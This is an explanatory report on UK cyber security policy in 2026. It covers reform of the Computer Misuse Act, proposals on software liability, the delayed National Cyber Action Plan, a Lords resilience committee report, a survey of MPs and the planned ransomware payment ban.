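The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authority, even with good intentions. A security researcher who suspects a flaw in a hospital's website may have to exploit it to be certain, which may be an offence. This will not deter a criminal, but it may stop a careful researcher from telling the hospital about the flaw.

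The government intends to reform the Act through the National Security Bill. In December 2025, Jarvis said ministers were looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. Martin reported in November 2026 that some people feared the proposed reforms would still fail to protect researchers. The limits are difficult to set because a defence covering only a few approved activities would leave researchers guessing whether a new technique was legal, while one covering anyone who claimed to be doing research could also be used by criminal hackers.

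MPs had tried to speed up the reform while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going through Parliament. One of the new clauses they debated on 16 June would have required a review of the Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). AI has made the reform more urgent because independent researchers can now find many more flaws, and they may risk prosecution each time they check one.

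### Who should pay for a breach

The proposal on liability is the least developed but could have the widest effect. The government said in October's Budget that it would consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Most of the cost now falls on the organisation attacked and its customers, because software contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay. The NCSC's chief technology officer says the industry lacks a financial reason to write secure products, and making suppliers liable would give them one.

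The objection to holding software suppliers liable for breaches is that a breach seldom has one cause. A supplier may sell a program with a serious flaw and then issue a patch that the customer leaves uninstalled for six months. Courts would have to divide the blame, and suppliers would raise prices to cover the risk. Companies also build much of their software on free code published by volunteers, who could not afford any liability. A narrower law might make commercial suppliers liable only if they ignored basic precautions or failed to offer a patch in reasonable time.

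Ministers have not answered these objections because they have not yet proposed a rule. If they decide to change the law after the consultation, they will also need time in Parliament to do so before the next general election.

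## How the announcement and the delays were received

As of 6 December 2026, the government has not published the National Cyber Action Plan, so critics can judge it only on its announcement, its reported outline and its delays. Most reactions are complaints about the delays or comments on measures that ministers have announced ahead of the plan.

### Headlines about a breach

Most of the coverage on 12 and 13 October led with Kanishka Narayan's warning that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". Few articles included much about the plan, because Narayan's written statement contained so little about it. As a result, the public heard very little about what the government wanted businesses to do.

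Narayan later called a serious breach "extremely likely". The phrase is not on the scale that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities, so it may not be a higher estimate than before, though it sounds like one. The forecast also can't be tested without a date and a definition of "serious". When the Cabinet Office announced the plan's ransomware measures in December, it cited the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as a sign of the threat, although it did not think that attack involved ransomware.

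### The Lords committee's report

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee made Parliament's broadest criticism in *Are we ready?* (2026), which 12 peers from several parties published on 16 November. They wrote that the country is underprepared and that the government "appears complacent" in the face of "potentially catastrophic risks".

The committee was writing about national emergencies of every kind, including wars, pandemics, floods and food shortages, although headlines in the technology press tied its charge of complacency to cyber security. None of the report's five chapters is about cyber security alone. The peers were at least as worried about medicines as they were about cyber security, after learning that Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025.

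They mainly argue that officials plan for one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, although a real crisis may spread from one service to the next. An attack on a cloud company, for instance, could stop card payments, hospital records and train bookings at once, and each sector's emergency plan might assume that the others were still working. DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026) describes some of the evidence for this. The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI and data science, told the committee how closely energy, transport, communications and finance depend on one another. It also warned against relying too much on foreign cloud platforms and argued for more AI expertise in the UK, which would probably benefit the institute.

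BT told the inquiry that it had access to only two ships for repairing undersea cables, one French-owned and generally unavailable, the other 35 years old. This is alarming because such cables carry about 95% of the world's data traffic, but a plan against hackers would do little to fix the shortage. The remedy is more ships, whether an anchor or a saboteur cuts the cable.

Two of the committee's figures on cyber attacks need some care. The committee says Britain's defence system faces more than 90,000 attempted attacks a year, or about 250 a day. This counts attempts on military systems, many of which may have been crude and automated, so it is a poor guide to the threat facing the shops and factories that the plan is meant to protect. The peers also put the cost of recovering from cyber attacks at £14.7 billion a year. In the NCSC's annual review, that figure is the total cost of malicious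 cyber activity to British organisations, of which recovery is only a part.

Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, answered "no" when a member asked whether the government's plans were adequate to the threat. Michael Brunton-Spall of the Government Cyber Unit told the peers that the public sector faced "critically high" risks with "extremely low levels of resilience". He was describing the systems that the Government Cyber Action Plan covers, not the wider economy. His evidence also weakens the charge of complacency, at least against officials. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, he said the government had been "very public" about these weaknesses and referred to three critical reviews from 2025, one of them the government's own.

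### What the peers want done

UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists nine key recommendations. Only one is mainly about cyber security, and none mentions the National Cyber Action Plan. The peers want ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation, give regulators enough money and staff to enforce it, and build expertise in Britain. They accept that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set useful minimum standards but think it covers too little.

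Other recommendations would affect how the country copes with an attack. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants a legal duty on companies and public bodies to hold regular stress tests, in which staff rehearse a crisis to find weaknesses. This duty would go further than the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which is voluntary. In a test, a water company might discover that its emergency telephone numbers are stored on computers that an attack would lock. The peers also want the government to examine whether small firms can afford cyber insurance, and to keep broadcast television, which would still reach people if an attack cut off the internet.

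Their proposal for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience is harder to assess. The committee found dozens of mostly uncoordinated committees, strategies and action plans, which a single minister could in theory coordinate. But several ministers and departments already share responsibility for cyber security, and a new minister without power over their budgets would be one more person to consult.

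The Cabinet Office thanked the committee and promised to review the report carefully. Its spokesperson agreed that national resilience needed action across government and society, and said that was "exactly what this government is doing". The reply did not address the complaint that the Bill is too narrow. Martin reported that peers had already defeated the government twice on the Bill in October. They voted for regular reviews of whether the law is fit for purpose, and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

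### Baroness Northover on the missing plan

The committee sent its report to be printed on 29 October, before officials missed their reported mid-November date for the plan. After they missed it, Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, told Martin that the continued absence of the plan was "not just frustrating, it is serious", and that the country could not allow more drift while the risks were growing.

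Northover belongs to an opposition party, so criticising the government is part of her job, but she had also just spent months hearing evidence on the subject. She criticised the lack of an overall plan but did not say which attack an earlier one might have prevented. That would be hard for anyone to show, because the plan's strongest measures need new laws before they can take effect.

### The survey of MPs

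The day after the peers reported, Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, covered NCC Group research on MPs' views, in which 51% believed Britain was failing to keep pace with growing cyber security risks and 47% thought the country was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. In the article's headline, MPs warn that the country is unprepared, but just under half held that view.

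Both results are too close to 50% to show clearly what most of the 650 MPs believe, unless a large share of them took part. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The balance of parties among those who responded matters too, because opposition MPs have a political reason to say the government is failing.

NCC Group has a commercial interest in the answers, because companies like it will get more work if ministers respond to worried MPs by requiring more protection. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, it described itself as a "global cyber security and software resilience business" and said it supports Britain's critical infrastructure directly. Its commercial interest may have influenced which questions it asked and which answers it publicised, though this does not make the results wrong.

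The company linked its findings to recent attacks on European supermarkets, in which hackers changed the temperature of refrigerators and spoiled the food. This is relevant to Britain because the Bill leaves out the food sector and, according to the Lords committee, nine retailers sell about 94.5% of British supermarket food. Shoppers can go elsewhere if one chain closes for a day, but they would have much less choice if a flaw affected three or four chains that had bought the same refrigeration system.

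### Industry and the broken-up department

Much of the industry's criticism has been about how Andy Burnham reorganised government in July. Unnamed industry figures told The Record that splitting the technology department threw away its main strength, which was having data, digital services and AI in one place. The government replied that technology was the foundation of all future industry rather than a separate part of the economy, and that it had put each function where it could have the most direct effect.

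The named critics from industry mostly work for suppliers. Grace Carter and Jake Taylor, who disagreed about moving cyber policy to the culture department, work for Elastic and Filigran, which both sell software to security teams. People in such jobs often know the practical problems better than ministers do, but they also benefit when organisations worry about security and have money to spend on it. Their doubts about how the government is organised are therefore more persuasive than their calls for investment. The same caution applies to some of the doubts about whether organisations are ready for Cyber Shield, though Galbraith, who raised that problem in November, is a journalist.

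### Whether cyber security is "low politics"

Some researchers think the delays happened because British politicians have long had little to gain from cyber security. Some of the remarks that journalists quote in support of this view were not about the plan.

In its July 2026 article on the plan's postponement, The Record reprinted a comment that Jamie MacColl, a research fellow at the think tank RUSI, had made during the 2024 election campaign. MacColl said that cyber security would not get the coverage or political will it deserved "until there is a major incident". At the time, London hospitals were cancelling operations because Qilin, a ransomware group linked to Russia, had attacked the blood-testing company Synnovis. Neither main party discussed the attack in any detail.

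By then Britain had had its major incident, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025. The government responded by underwriting a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers. The loan was almost ten times the size of the cyber package in this October's Budget, although a guarantee costs the state nothing if the borrower repays. The attack got plenty of coverage, and ministers wrote to leading companies that October and introduced the Bill in November. But they had delayed the Bill in September because of a cabinet reshuffle, and they missed their end-of-year deadline for publishing the strategy. MacColl's prediction therefore seems about half right, because the incident brought attention and some action but did not keep the government to its timetable.

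MacColl's view had changed by January 2026, when he discussed the Government Cyber Action Plan. He saw "more of a sense of urgency" about both the government's systems and the country as a whole, according to RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). But he doubted whether the measures and funding were enough to make a difference. The same question will apply to the national plan once its schedule is public.

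Tim Stevens, who leads the cyber security research group at King's College London, told The Record that Britain had always treated the subject as "low politics", meaning a matter for officials rather than for parties to fight over. He said a minister who makes it a political issue and then fails to fix it may suffer for it. The article does not date his remark, which is about British politics in general rather than a particular delay. This habit would explain why governments of both main parties have moved slowly. His description fits this autumn less well, because Narayan and Burnham have both chosen to warn the public about AI attacks, and so have given voters something to blame them for.

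Another RUSI comment, published in The Record in January and reproduced on RUSI's website, suggests that politics can also speed a document up. It describes the timing of the Government Cyber Action Plan as partly meant to soften criticism of the Bill, which, unlike the equivalent European Union rules, leaves out most of the public sector.

### First reactions to the ransomware measures

Journalists finally saw some of the plan's contents on 3 December. The press concentrated on the ban on ransomware payments. Zorz (2026), for example, was headlined *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. Martin drew attention to what the government had dropped.

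In 2025 ministers promised to develop a "payment prevention regime", under which victims outside the ban would have to tell officials before paying. Neither the press release nor Dan Jarvis's written statement to Parliament mentioned it. Victims will now disclose a payment only after making it. Officials will then have to rely on sanctions law, and British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

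Jarvis told Parliament that medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. The press release said this would ensure that "all cases of ransomware are logged", which cannot be right because small organisations are exempt. The government will only encourage them to report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year. A water company that also came under the Bill could have to send the authorities four reports within a month.

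Martin also asked how the ban would deter criminals who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. The problem is more serious for infrastructure companies, because the government will keep its list of them secret, than for schools, councils and hospitals, which are easy to recognise. A gang that has locked a little-known software supplier's computers may not believe that the company is banned from paying, and a company outside the ban could falsely claim to be covered.

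### The government's defence

The government has responded to critics by saying that the work has continued without the document. When the plan was delayed in July, a spokesperson told The Record that protecting national security was the government's "first duty" and pointed to the Bill, the pledge and the NCSC's help for organisations. At the time, the Bill had not yet passed the Lords and ministers had not formally launched the pledge, so only the NCSC's help was fully under way.

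Officials told Martin that the delays gave a misleading picture of how much they were doing. That case was stronger by November, when they could point to the search for flaws in government code, the planned National Security Bill and the money in October's Budget. The Budget's £154 million cyber package includes a new centre in Manchester to train government experts in cyber security and AI. The money for AISI and the National Agentic Security Unit must be mostly or entirely on top of that package, which would bring the total to about £314 million, though over different periods.

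The January plan for the government's own systems adds £210 million, and small businesses are to get £90 million, but only the £90 million is officially part of the National Cyber Action Plan. Over half of the Budget sum goes to the safety of AI models and agents.

The government told The Record in July and November that it remained committed to publishing the plan. The December commitment is firmer because it names a week and a minister, and the government has already released part of the contents.

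### How far the delays support the critics

The record clearly supports the complaint that the government has been unreliable about dates. Ministers missed both deadlines they had set in public, the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The other missed dates came only from anonymous sources. If Jarvis launches the plan on 9 December, it will arrive 19 months after Pat McFadden first promised it and about 11 months after his end-of-2025 deadline.

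Low political priority plausibly explains some of this. Keir Starmer's resignation would have held up many policies, and it was reasonable not to commit a new prime minister to a plan he had not approved. Yet ministers still launched the pledge at Downing Street the day after the plan had been due. The November delay has no public explanation.

The delays to the laws are better evidence of neglect because they go back further. Rishi Sunak's government described the old rules as "updated" although it had not brought the Bill to Parliament. Three prime ministers from two parties share responsibility for the slow progress of the Bill and the ransomware measures, which fits Stevens's account better than any charge against Burnham alone.

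The delays are weaker evidence of complacency, since a worried government can still be slow, and this one has repeatedly warned of attacks. Companies signed the pledge and departments fixed their code even though the plan had not been published.

The delay has probably most harmed organisations that needed to make decisions this year. A manufacturer deciding whether to replace an old control system could not know whether the government would offer help or set a deadline. Ministers have also lost time to carry out the plan. If they had published it at the end of 2025, they would have had more than three and a half years before the latest date for the next general election. About a quarter of that time has now passed.
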